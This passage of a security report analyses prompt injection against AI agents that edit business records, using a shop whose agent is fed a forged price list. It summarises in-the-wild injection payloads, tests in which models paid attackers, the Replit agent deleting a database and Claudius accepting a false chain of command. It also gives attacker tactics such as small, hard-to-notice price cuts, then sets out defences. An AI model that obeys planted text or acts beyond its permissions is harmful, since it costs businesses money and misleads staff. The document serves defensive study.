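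ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello calling this "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He says the attacks succeed only when the tools run without a person approving each action. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its test used ServiceNow's own agents and default settings, so other companies could have had the same setup without choosing it.

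A new administrator is easy to spot in the list of administrators, but few companies check that list daily. The log may not help much either, because a change the agent makes with a real administrator's permissions could look like that administrator's work.

Persuasion can also confuse an agent about who is in charge. During a vote on a name for Project Vend's manager, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that another employee, Mihir, was now the actual head of the business, and the people running the experiment had to step in. The harm was trivial, but an agent that accepts such a claim and can edit user accounts might give the impostor an executive's access.

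### Deleted records

Deleting a company's records can hurt it badly, though it seldom earns anyone money directly. A competitor would benefit if a shop's catalogue disappeared in the week before Christmas. A less noticeable deletion, of a single unpaid order, would benefit the customer who owes the money.

A deletion that empties a shop's website gets attention within minutes, but a single deleted order leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong. To find the gap, the shop would have to compare its order list with something else, such as its delivery records.

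Agents have also deleted data without any attacker. In 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform wiped a live database by mistake. The incident shows only that the agent had permission to delete the data, not whether planted text can trigger a deletion. People have certainly been trying to trigger deletions that way.

### What real attackers have planted

The Salesforce and ServiceNow attacks took place in tests. To find out what outsiders plant in practice, several security teams have searched the public web for text aimed at AI agents.

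The widest search for prompt injections is Google's, which used Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and checked the remaining ones by hand. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine attempts were pranks, efforts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, notes to help an assistant summarise a page, or ways to keep AI agents away.

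A few of the injections Google found aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Google concluded in April 2026 that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published methods at scale. It also found that the number of injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be only a handful of websites.

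Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that attackers are now actively using prompt injection. Its twelve cases include a hidden line that tells an AI to delete its database, and pages meant to make agents buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

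Those percentages measure what people wrote and don't show how agents responded. Unit 42 has little information about which attempts succeed, so it rates the severity of each by the attacker's intent. The hidden line about the database gets the top rating, "critical", although nothing suggests that any agent obeyed it.

Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in April 2026. Mayur Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes what each was for:

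| Aim of the planted text | Number |
|---|---|
| Get money (a $5,000 PayPal payment, a donation) | 2 |
| Make the AI refuse to answer | 2 |
| Send visitors to a website or promote its author | 2 |
| Delete files, apparently backups | 1 |
| Obtain a secret access key | 1 |
| Open a website's administration page | 1 |
| Hijack the AI's output, perhaps as a test | 1 |

Sewani takes similarities between the texts as a sign of organised tools, and he considers the PayPal text ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps. He may be right, but the collection also includes requests for a poem about corn and for the word "cows", and he doesn't name a victim of any of the ten texts.

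*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, another security vendor, also tests whether the injected text works. It examines two fraudulent websites. One posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software, and its hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error and gave them a payment link. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one.

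Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it on 26 models. On the first of two test sites, four models, all released in 2024 or 2025, made a payment: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The second site, which imitated DeBank, fooled one model when the agent saw it alongside other web sources and a different model when the agent saw it alone. It fooled no models when the agent could also compare it with the real DeBank site.

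The company overstates these results by calling them "measurable real-world impact". The payments took place in a closed test environment with no real money and no spending limit. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments probably came from something else.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attacker chose prices of $1 to $5 to stay within the spending limits that companies typically set for agents. An attacker who alters business records could also stay under a limit, for instance by lowering prices by 4% if the shop only reviews changes above 5%.

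Adding up the cases in these reports would count some twice. The PayPal text is in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's collections, and the running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake documentation.

The four reports contain no confirmed case of prompt injection causing a bulk price change at a real company. The planted text they describe in detail includes no instructions to change a price, a customer's address or a supplier's bank account. The closest examples are instructions to delete data.

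This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the searches didn't cover the places where that kind of attack would probably appear. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page doesn't know which agent will read them or what tools it has, but can reasonably guess that it can make payments or delete things. Only someone targeting the shop would have a reason to change the price of record 812, and that person would use the shop's mailbox or review page, just as Zenity used a support form and Costello used a ticket. Google's archive doesn't contain private mailboxes, and it skips websites that require a login.

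A shop might not recognise an attack that changes its prices. A kettle priced at 2.00 looks like a supplier's typing mistake or a fault in the agent. To tell the difference, the shop would need to have kept the email the agent was reading when it made the change.

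## How a wrong price spreads through connected systems, and how fast

Suppose the impostor's price list has worked, and at 9:00 on a Tuesday the shop's agent changes the kettle's cost to 1.43 and its price to 2.00. At first, only two numbers in one database, the shop's catalogue, are wrong, and a clerk could correct them in a minute. But the shop's other systems read the catalogue, so by evening the false price could be on a marketplace and in several hundred orders, and could indirectly affect a forecast of how many kettles to buy next month.

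The timings in this example are illustrative. Real ones vary a lot because each shop, or its software supplier, decides how often one system copies data from another.

### Where the price goes

Customers see the false price on the shop's website first, though perhaps not immediately. A busy site usually shows a saved, or cached, copy of the page instead of looking up the price for each visitor. If the site refreshes that copy every 15 minutes, the kettle appears at 2.00 by 9:15 at the latest. The cache also delays the correction, so if a clerk restores the right price at 11:00, some visitors may still see 2.00 until 11:15.

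The shop also sells through a marketplace and advertises on search engines and comparison sites. It sends them a product feed, a list of its products with current prices and stock levels. Suppose the marketplace feed goes out at 45 minutes past every hour and the advertising feed once a day. The marketplace gets the false price at 9:45 and the correction at 11:45.

If the false price is in the catalogue for two hours, a daily advertising feed has only a one in twelve chance of picking it up. But if it does, the ads show the wrong price for the next 24 hours unless someone sends an extra feed. On average, the ads are wrong for two hours, as long as the catalogue was, so an infrequent feed makes exposure rarer and longer without reducing the average. An attacker who watches the shop's ads for a week could probably work out when the feed runs and send the email just before it.

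Competitors' systems read the price too. Many marketplace sellers use repricing software, which continually adjusts prices to undercut rivals, as The Conversation explains. When the kettle appears at 2.00, a rival's software may cut its own price to 1.99. A rival that has set a minimum price might stop at 15.00 instead, but it still loses money because of somebody else's false record.

Each sale then copies the price from the catalogue. The order for a kettle bought at 9:40 records a price of 2.00, and the invoice, card payment and accounting entry all take that price from the order, so correcting the catalogue does not change any of these records.

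Restocking software spreads the error through sales quantities. Suppose a shop normally sells 10 kettles a day, sells 500 on Tuesday because of the wrong price, and forecasts demand from the average of the last 28 days. The forecast jumps from 10 a day to 27.5. Even if the price is corrected by Tuesday lunchtime, so that a price check on Wednesday finds nothing wrong, the software will order almost three times as many kettles as the shop needs over the next four weeks.

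### Why later checks accept the false value

The edit turns a claim in a stranger's email into the kettle's official cost, and 1.43 now looks like every other cost in the catalogue. If the catalogue records the source of each value, a clerk can trace the figure back to the email. If it records only the value and the account that last changed it, the clerk will see an authorised edit by the shop's own agent.

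A check can't find the error if it only compares the catalogue's figures with each other. Suppose the shop's daily report flags any product with an unusually thin profit margin. With the correct figures, the kettle costs 14.28 and sells for 19.99, a margin of 28.6%. With the false figures, it costs 1.43 and sells for 2.00, a margin of 28.5%, so the report doesn't flag it.

To catch the error, the shop has to compare the price with something that doesn't come from the catalogue, such as the supplier's last invoice. A source that looks independent may still reflect the error. For example, if rivals' repricing software has lowered their kettle prices in response, the false price will look correct next to theirs.

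Other agents at the shop may also read the catalogue. One might write the weekly newsletter, choose the products with the largest price cuts, and put the kettle at the top. Another might answer customers' questions and, after checking the catalogue, confirm that the kettle costs 2.00. A filter that screens these agents' input for planted instructions would find nothing, because the attack reaches them only as a wrong price.

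*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that deliberately introduces 15 types of fault into multi-agent systems and measures how well they cope. On one type, "blind trust" between agents, GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, which Meiklejohn attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance. Linear pipelines, where each agent hands its work to the next, were extremely vulnerable, while designs in which agents work iteratively scored between 79% and 91%. Both models are more than a year old, so the scores may not hold for current ones. The finding about pipelines is probably more durable, and the shop's system is a pipeline in which one agent edits the catalogue, another writes the newsletter from it, and no step goes back to the email.

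OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, included Cascading Failures in its December 2025 top ten risks for AI agents. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI, quotes OWASP's definition, which covers "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The spread of a false price therefore counts whether the price came from an injection, a persuasive customer or a typing mistake. *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a lesson based on the OWASP list from the training company SecureFlag, describes a planning agent that takes in a planted instruction and produces a plan that looks reasonable. Other agents carry out the plan, and because each trusts the previous agent's output, the mistake spreads into refunds, user permissions and software releases.

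That scenario is hypothetical, and the OWASP project offers little evidence of how often it happens. In their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries, such as the Replit deletion for rogue agents. They name none for cascading failures, and write only that false signals "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". The mechanism is plausible, since ordinary software already fails this way, but the entry is better read as a warning about what could happen.

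### What a wrong price costs

The loss depends on the exposure time, which runs from when the false value is written until the last connected system stops using it. In the kettle example, the agent wrote the false price at 9:00, the clerk corrected it in the shop's catalogue at 11:00, and the marketplace stopped using it at 11:45. The exposure time was 2.75 hours, including 45 minutes after the correction.

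A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the loss:

L = T × Σ [b(p − p′) + x(c − p′)]

- L is the loss and T is the exposure time in hours.
- b is the number of units the shop usually sells per hour.
- x is the number of extra units it sells per hour because of the wrong price.
- p is the right price, p′ is the wrong price, and c is what one unit costs the shop.
- Σ means that the shop works out the part in brackets for each altered product and adds up the results.

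The formula calculates the loss differently for the two groups of buyers. The usual customers would have bought at the right price, so on each sale the shop loses the difference between the right price and the wrong one. The extra customers would not have bought at the right price, so on each of them the shop loses what the item cost it minus what the customer paid.

Suppose a larger shop sells 300 items an hour at $40 each and pays $25 for each. Planted text leads its agent to cut every price to $4, and news of the low prices spreads, so the shop sells an extra 1,200 items an hour. It loses 300 × $36 = $10,800 an hour on its usual customers and 1,200 × $21 = $25,200 on the new ones. The total loss is $36,000 an hour, or $99,000 over 2.75 hours. Ending the exposure half an hour sooner would save $18,000.

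Now suppose the planted text cuts the prices by only 3%, to $38.80. Nobody rushes to buy, so x is zero, and the shop loses 300 × $1.20 = $360 an hour, a hundredth of the hourly loss in the first case. But nobody notices for 30 days, or 720 hours, so the total loss is $259,200, more than two and a half times the total in the first case.

Small price changes are worrying mainly because they are hard to notice. A price of $4 attracts a crowd of buyers, which increases the loss but also makes the error easier to notice. A price of $38.80 attracts no crowd, and the shop's margin slips from 37.5% to 35.6%, which a manager could easily attribute to a slow month. SecureFlag's warning signs for a cascading failure include commands that fan out quickly, repeated identical requests and agents caught in loops. A 3% cut made in one bulk edit, or spread over a few weeks of ordinary-looking updates, might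 produce none of them.

The second case depends heavily on the assumption that x is zero. At $38.80 the shop still makes $13.80 on each extra sale, so about 26 extra sales an hour, or 9% more than usual, would cancel the loss. Shoppers who compare prices might well respond that strongly to a 3% cut. The assumption fits better when buyers don't respond to the price, for example when the false value is a discount on the account of a business customer that orders the same quantity every month.

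The first case probably overstates the loss for other reasons. In the last half hour of the kettle's exposure, only the marketplace showed the wrong price, but the formula applies the shop's full hourly loss to the whole period. A shop with several sales channels can get a better estimate by calculating the loss separately for each channel, using that channel's exposure time. Stock also runs out, and a shop may be able to cancel some orders before shipping them, depending on its terms and on how the law treats obvious pricing mistakes.

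The formula also works for prices that are too high, if x is negative for lost sales. When the price is so high that all 300 usual customers go elsewhere, the terms with p′ cancel and the shop loses 300 × ($40 − $25) = $4,500 an hour, its ordinary profit. That is an eighth of the hourly loss in the $4 case, so a competitor would have to keep the price too high for eight times as long to do the same damage.

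### RepricerExpress: one hour at a penny

There is no confirmed injection of this kind to study, so evidence on speed has to come from ordinary software failures and human mistakes. The case closest to the shop's situation happened on Amazon's UK site on Friday 12 December 2014. Between 7 and 8 pm, RepricerExpress, a repricing tool made by a company in Derry, cut the prices of independent sellers' products to as little as 1p. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the tool was never supposed to go below the minimum price each seller had set. That safeguard was part of the same software and also failed.

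Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games on the site, told The Guardian that he found out when a competitor phoned to ask whether he knew all his listings were priced at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, with people buying 10, 50 or 100 copies of everything. An x of 1,200 an hour across a whole shop is therefore plausible.

Estimates of the damage vary, and none is final. Le Corre thought the error could have cost him more than £100,000. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) reported that some sellers lost up to $30,000, and one games retailer told Channel 4 News, in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), that his company had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* put the possible total at hundreds of thousands of pounds. In Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were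 Slashed To 1p* (2014), FeedVisor, a rival repricing company, put the reach much higher, at around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items. The item figure counts listings, not sales, and FeedVisor had an interest in its competitor's failure looking big.

The prices were wrong for an hour. Amazon cancelled many of the orders, but days later sellers complained that it was still dispatching others.

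Buyers may now find a wrong price in much less than an hour. In *URGENT*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how the fees would change. In that minute customers, probably bots, bought 30 units, and 18 had shipped by the time of the post. Nobody has verified the story. If it is roughly right, a shop can lose a lot of money even if it corrects a false price within a few minutes.

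### Bithumb: coins that existed only in the ledger

On Friday 6 February 2026, the Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to give customers who had joined a promotion prizes worth 620,000 won in total, about $430. An employee typed the unit as "BTC" instead of "won", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion* (2026). At about 7 p.m. the exchange credited 620,000 bitcoins to 249 customers, an average of 2,490 each.

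Bithumb mistakenly recorded a payout of 620,000 bitcoins, more than 14 times what it held. *Bithumb promises payback to users hit by system mishap* (Yoon, 2026) reports that the exchange held 42,619 bitcoins for its customers and owned 175 itself. Exchanges like Bithumb record trades in an internal ledger, not on the blockchain, and *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) explains that nothing in the system blocked a payout larger than the exchange's holdings. The trading system treated the ledger as the system of record, so once the coins were entered there, customers could sell them like any others.

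Bithumb noticed the mistake after 20 minutes and froze the accounts 15 to 20 minutes later, at 7:35 or 7:40 depending on the report. By then customers had sold or transferred 1,788 bitcoins, only 0.3% of the mistaken coins but enough to make the price on Bithumb fall sharply. Other customers then sold in panic, and 30 had their holdings forcibly liquidated. These customers had received none of the mistaken coins but lost money because of the price drop, as a rival kettle seller could because of the shop's false price.

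Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the coins before anyone could sell them, and 93% of the rest. About 125 bitcoins, worth roughly 13 billion won, were still missing in the first days. Bithumb first estimated its customers' losses at around 1 billion won, but Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, reported in June that it had reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won. Bithumb had promised panic sellers a 10% bonus on top of the price difference, but that can't explain most of the gap between the two figures. An early estimate made before complaints come in is likely to be too low.

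### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what happened in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one. That server still had old code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Orders with the flag therefore started Power Peg on the missed server, where it no longer kept count of the shares it had traded. To fill 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market and traded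 397 million shares.

Another part of Knight's system registered that the 212 orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the server. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, since Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as trading began, but they couldn't stop the buildup for 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system and no automatic limit linked to its orders, although a US rule on market access already required such limits. While trying to fix the problem, Knight made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

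An earlier loss at Knight looks more like one caused by a false price. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend test using invented data, and on Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes automatically. The error cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only that one system afterwards and not asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that his company had also had earlier errors, two very small mistaken payouts before February, and had changed its system in response.

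### Google Cloud: blank fields around the world in seconds

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Its Service Control component checks whether each request to those services is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025, a policy update with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The resulting outage disrupted checkout and payments at Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, which reproduced Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

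The database copied the update to every region within seconds, as Google had designed it to, because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control crashed everywhere when it tried to process the blank fields. Two weeks earlier, Google had taken the standard precaution of releasing the faulty code region by region, so engineers could spot a problem before it reached everyone. That didn't help because the code ran only when a policy of this kind arrived, and the data didn't go out region by region.

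Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They took 40 minutes to switch off the faulty part everywhere, and up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to restore one of the largest regions, where the restarting servers overloaded the database. Google Cloud's first account of the outage, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), gives the total as three hours. A timeline from the monitoring service Pingoru, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), shows 7 hours and 27 minutes between the start and the final all-clear. Some of Google's products recovered later than others, so the total depends heavily on the end point chosen.

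Google doesn't give a figure for financial losses. It reports that the outage took down its own status page, which delayed its first notice to customers by about an hour, and that some customers lost their monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. The kitchen shop's margin report had a similar weakness, since it relied on the catalogue it was supposed to check.

### How much of this applies to agents

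In none of the four incidents did an attacker or a language model play a part. They do show what connected software does with a wrong value or command, and that part doesn't depend on who made the mistake. A marketplace would copy a penny price from an agent as quickly as it copied one from RepricerExpress. The response times are useful too:

| Incident | When someone noticed | When the error stopped |
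|---|---|---|
| RepricerExpress | Unknown; one seller heard from a competitor | After about 1 hour |
| Bithumb | After 20 minutes | After 35 to 40 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Almost immediately | After 45 minutes |
| Google Cloud | Within 2 minutes | After 40 minutes, with recovery taking hours in places |

Three large firms with staff on duty needed at least 35 minutes to stop an obvious error. In the worked example with the $4 price, a 35-minute delay costs $21,000. The kitchen shop has no reason to expect to respond faster on a Friday evening, when the RepricerExpress and Bithumb errors both began. The timing of those errors was chance, but an attacker who emails the shop a false price list can choose when to send it.

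The losses transfer less well, because Knight was trading shares with its own money and a kitchen shop could not lose $10 million a minute. The incidents don't help estimate how often an agent will write a false value. They are also a biased sample, because all of them were large enough to reach newspapers or regulators. A seller whose prices were 3% too low for a month would not have made the news and might never have found out, so exposure times for small errors are probably much longer than any in the table.

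Agents may also be slower than these systems, at least at first. If the shop's agent needs three seconds for each tool call and changes one product at a time, it will take ten hours to reprice 12,000 products, and someone may notice before it finishes. With a bulk update function, it can reprice them all in one call.

An agent can also repeat the error, whereas the Bithumb employee could not once the exchange had frozen the accounts. The impostor's price list is still in the mailbox after the clerk restores the kettle's price to 19.99. If the agent processes that email again, or the impostor sends another, the price goes back to 2.00 and a new exposure time begins.

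## Limiting the records, fields and values an agent can write

Restoring the kettle's price does not protect the shop from the next false price list. The shop can try to make its agent harder to fool, and it can limit what the agent can write if it is fooled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Meta both advise companies to rely mainly on such limits.

### Planning for injections that succeed

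David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never go away, so he wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. Ordinary program code applies these the same way every time, without a language model. He tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

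Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same assumption into a test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes text from sources the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change data or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The shop's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails and edits the live catalogue without supervision. To pass the test, the shop would have to accept emails only from senders it trusts, keep the agent away from the live catalogue, or let it only propose changes. Meta admits that the rule fits some valuable uses badly. Its example is a background process in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective, which also fairly describes the shop's agent.

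Meta presents its rule as temporary, applying "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Recent results give some support to the hope that better models will eventually make such limits unnecessary. OpenAI's Astra resists all but 0.21% of the company's own indirect attacks, and Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack in its browser test of Opus 5.

Those results cover only planted instructions. Forged data fooled the GPT-5.2 agent that Choi and colleagues tested about half the time.

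Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each email has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, 500 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison similarly calls a filter's 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. A rule that no kettle may sell for less than 15.71 applies no matter how many emails the attacker sends.

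The shop doesn't have to choose. It can run the newest model and set a price floor on the same afternoon.

### Five controls and three attacks

The table shows how five controls, listed from strictest to loosest, handle three attacks from earlier in the chain. In the first attack, a review contains an order to set every price to 0.01. In the second, an email that appears to come from the supplier gives the kettle's cost as 1.43 instead of 14.28. In the third, an outsider forges either the purchasing manager's address or a record number. Each row assumes that the shop uses only the control listed there.

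| Control | Planted instruction | False cost in a price list | Forged sender or record number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops it | Stops it | Stops both |
| Separate account for each task | Stops it | No effect | Stops the forged sender only |
| Row and field permissions | Stops it | Confines it to one supplier's products | Stops the sender, and some forged numbers |
| Narrow tools | Stops it | No effect | Stops the sender, and the number if the tool looks it up |
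| Fixed bounds on values | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits false prices, not deletions |

With read-only access, the agent can read price lists and suggest changes, which a clerk then types in. An injected agent can't write to the catalogue itself, but it can still mislead the clerk, who may copy 1.43 from its summary without opening the email. The shop also has to check which other agents this one can call. In Costello's ServiceNow test, an agent that couldn't edit records passed the job to one that could.

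### Separate accounts for separate tasks

Reviews and price lists need different edits, so the shop can run its agent separately for each, under two accounts. The review account can correct descriptions, and the price-list account can change wholesale costs. An instruction in a review then cannot change a price. This is a workable version of the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Reviewers can still influence descriptions, which is why the shop wanted an agent to read reviews.

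Ordinary software has to pick the account for each run, based on where the text arrived, because planted text can influence the choice if the model makes it. Each run also needs a fresh prompt. Otherwise, the text of a review is still in the prompt when the agent works on the price lists.

The same separation protects against emails forged to look like they came from the purchasing manager. If managers change prices through the catalogue's own staff login, the agent that reads outside email never needs permission to follow a manager's orders. Without that permission, an attacker gains nothing by imitating the manager's address, even perfectly.

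OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. Two accounts with the same broad rights would make the shop's log easier to follow but wouldn't limit what either account could write.

### Permissions by row and field

In a database table, each record is a row and each kind of fact about it is a field. Row permissions control which records an account can edit, and field permissions control which fields. Tenable's AI travel agent, for example, should not have been able to edit the price field.

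The shop's agent doesn't need to write prices. It can write the wholesale cost, and a small program can add the 40% markup. If the agent has no write access to the price field, the database rejects an injected instruction to set every price to 0.01. An attacker could still make the agent set every cost to 0.01, with much the same result, so the permissions also have to cover any field that another program uses to calculate a price.

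Row permissions reduce the number of products at risk. If the kettle supplier provides 40 of the 12,000 products, an agent processing its price lists needs to edit only those 40. The shop can give the agent a separate account for each supplier and let the mail software choose the account based on the sender's verified address. A forged record number then fails if it points to another supplier's product, but it still works if it swaps the toaster for the kettle and both come from the same supplier. Withholding the right to delete also limits the damage, since an agent that can only mark products as discontinued leaves their records in place.

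If the shop sets these permissions on the account in the catalogue, they apply whether an agent uses a connector or a browser. A connector can refuse to change a price, but some agents operate a browser, and the connector's rules don't apply in a signed-in browser session.

### Narrow tools

Many connectors offer a general update tool that takes a record number, a field name and a new value. The agent can use it to make any edit its account allows. A narrow tool does one job, such as recording a new cost for a single product. If the shop's agent has only tools for recording costs, correcting descriptions and marking products as discontinued, it cannot change a price, whatever instructions the review contains.

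Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends this kind of restriction. The patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and the researchers consider the added security worth that limitation. A general office assistant would lose a lot of its usefulness, but the shop would lose very little because it wants perhaps three kinds of edit.

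The most useful narrow tools don't accept the value that an attacker would want to falsify. In the Amazon benchmark's dispute, the buyer's evidence includes a request for a $1,074.99 refund, but the order record lists $899.99 as the authorised amount. A refund tool that accepts an amount can pay either figure, whereas one that accepts only an order number and reads the amount from the order record can pay only $899.99. The same approach works against forged record numbers if the tool takes the supplier's product code and looks up the catalogue record itself.

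It doesn't work for the kettle's cost, because no existing record in the catalogue contains the new cost, so the agent has to get it from the supplier. Narrow tools also don't limit how often the agent uses them. Tenable's agent could fetch only one reservation per call, so it made several calls. Limiting the number and speed of changes is a separate control.

### Fixed bounds

A bound is a rule in ordinary software that rejects any value outside a set range. For the shop, the obvious bound is a minimum selling price, say 10% above what the item cost.

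The shop should calculate the price floor from a cost the agent can't edit, such as the one on the last invoice the shop paid. That gives a floor of 15.71, so the database rejects the false price of 2.00. If the shop used the catalogue cost instead, the false cost of 1.43 would lower the floor to 1.57 and the false price would pass.

A price floor above cost limits how much a shop can lose when an attack cuts its prices. The larger shop in the earlier example sold 300 items an hour at $40, paid $25 for each, and lost $36,000 an hour when its prices fell to $4. Most of that loss came from new customers buying below cost. With a floor of $27.50, each new customer brings in a profit of $2.50, so the shop can lose only the discount to its usual customers. That is at most 300 × $12.50 = $3,750 an hour, about a tenth of the original loss, even if no one notices the attack.

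The same reasoning can set bounds on the cost field. With a markup of m, the price stays at or above the true cost as long as the false cost is lower than the true cost by no more than a fraction m/(1 + m). For the shop's 40% markup, that is 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%. A rule that sends any larger drop to a clerk would catch the false cost of 1.43, and a supplier's real price cuts would rarely trigger it.

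A rule that only compares a new value with the current one can be bypassed by repeated small changes. If the shop allows any price change of up to 5%, seven successive cuts of 5% take the kettle from 19.99 to 13.96, which is less than the shop paid for it. The rule has to compare the new price with a fixed value, such as the cost on the last paid invoice or the price at the start of the month.

The limit also has to be enforced outside the software it restrains, unlike the minimum prices in RepricerExpress, which failed along with the rest of the tool. A minimum-price constraint in the catalogue database would reject a penny price from a faulty repricing tool or an agent under prompt injection. It would miss a 90% discount code, because the code doesn't change the product's price. The shop needs a minimum for what the customer finally pays, and a rule that total refunds on an order can't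 exceed what the customer paid.

Bounds can also block legitimate changes. A clearance sale may sell kettles below cost, for example, and then a person has to remove the minimum price. Some fields, such as a supplier's bank account number, have no sensible range. A single false account number could cost the shop 40,000, so it is probably best to give the agent no access to bank details.

Rejected edits are worth recording. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. If the shop's database rejects a kettle price of 0.01, someone should promptly check that day's emails for injected instructions.

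### Checking where a value came from

Controls that let an agent write costs won't stop it from writing a false cost within the permitted range. If the system also records each value's provenance, meaning the source it came from, a program can accept or reject a number according to who supplied it, even if the number looks ordinary.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works this way. So does FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Both use two language models. According to TechSpot, CaMeL's planning model never sees raw emails, and its second model reads them but has no tools or memory. A price list might go through such a system like this:

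1. The shop lists which sources may decide which fields. Staff and the product's supplier may set its wholesale cost, but only staff may set the markup.
2. The mail software attaches a label to the email's contents, naming the account that sent it.
3. The planning model works from the shop's instructions. It decides to take a cost from the email and write it to the catalogue, and it refers to the email by a placeholder.
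4. The second model reads the email and returns the cost. Its answer keeps the email's label.
5. If the software calculates a price from the cost and the markup, the price gets the labels of both.
6. Before the edit runs, a program compares the labels with the shop's list. It blocks the edit or asks a person if a label isn't on the list.

The rule can be written with sets. Let W(v) be the set of parties who could have influenced a value v, and A(f) the set of parties allowed to decide field f. A value computed from two others takes the union of their sets, so if a price is computed from a cost and a markup, W(price) = W(cost) ∪ W(markup). The program lets the agent write v to f only if every party in W(v) is also in A(f), or W(v) ⊆ A(f). If an impostor writing from an unknown address could have influenced v, W(v) includes a party that isn't in A(f), and the program rejects the edit.

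The simplest version in the paper by Costa and colleagues has only two labels, trusted and untrusted. It allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all the values in it are trusted. This rule would not work for the shop, because every price list comes from outside. FIDES can also set a separate requirement for each value in a call. For example, it could require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but allow the text to draw on a web search.

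The check stops the planted instruction because the planning model never reads the review. It also stops a forged sender, because the forged address is in the body of the attacker's email and keeps the attacker's label, however convincing it looks to a model. And it stops a supplier from changing the retail markup through a price list, because suppliers aren't allowed to set that field.

Zhang and colleagues note that systems like CaMeL and FIDES enforce rules about where data comes from but don't establish that it is true. An attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can therefore send a false cost that passes these rules, because its source label is correct. Of the two protections, source rules and a bound on the cost field, only the bound can still help in this case.

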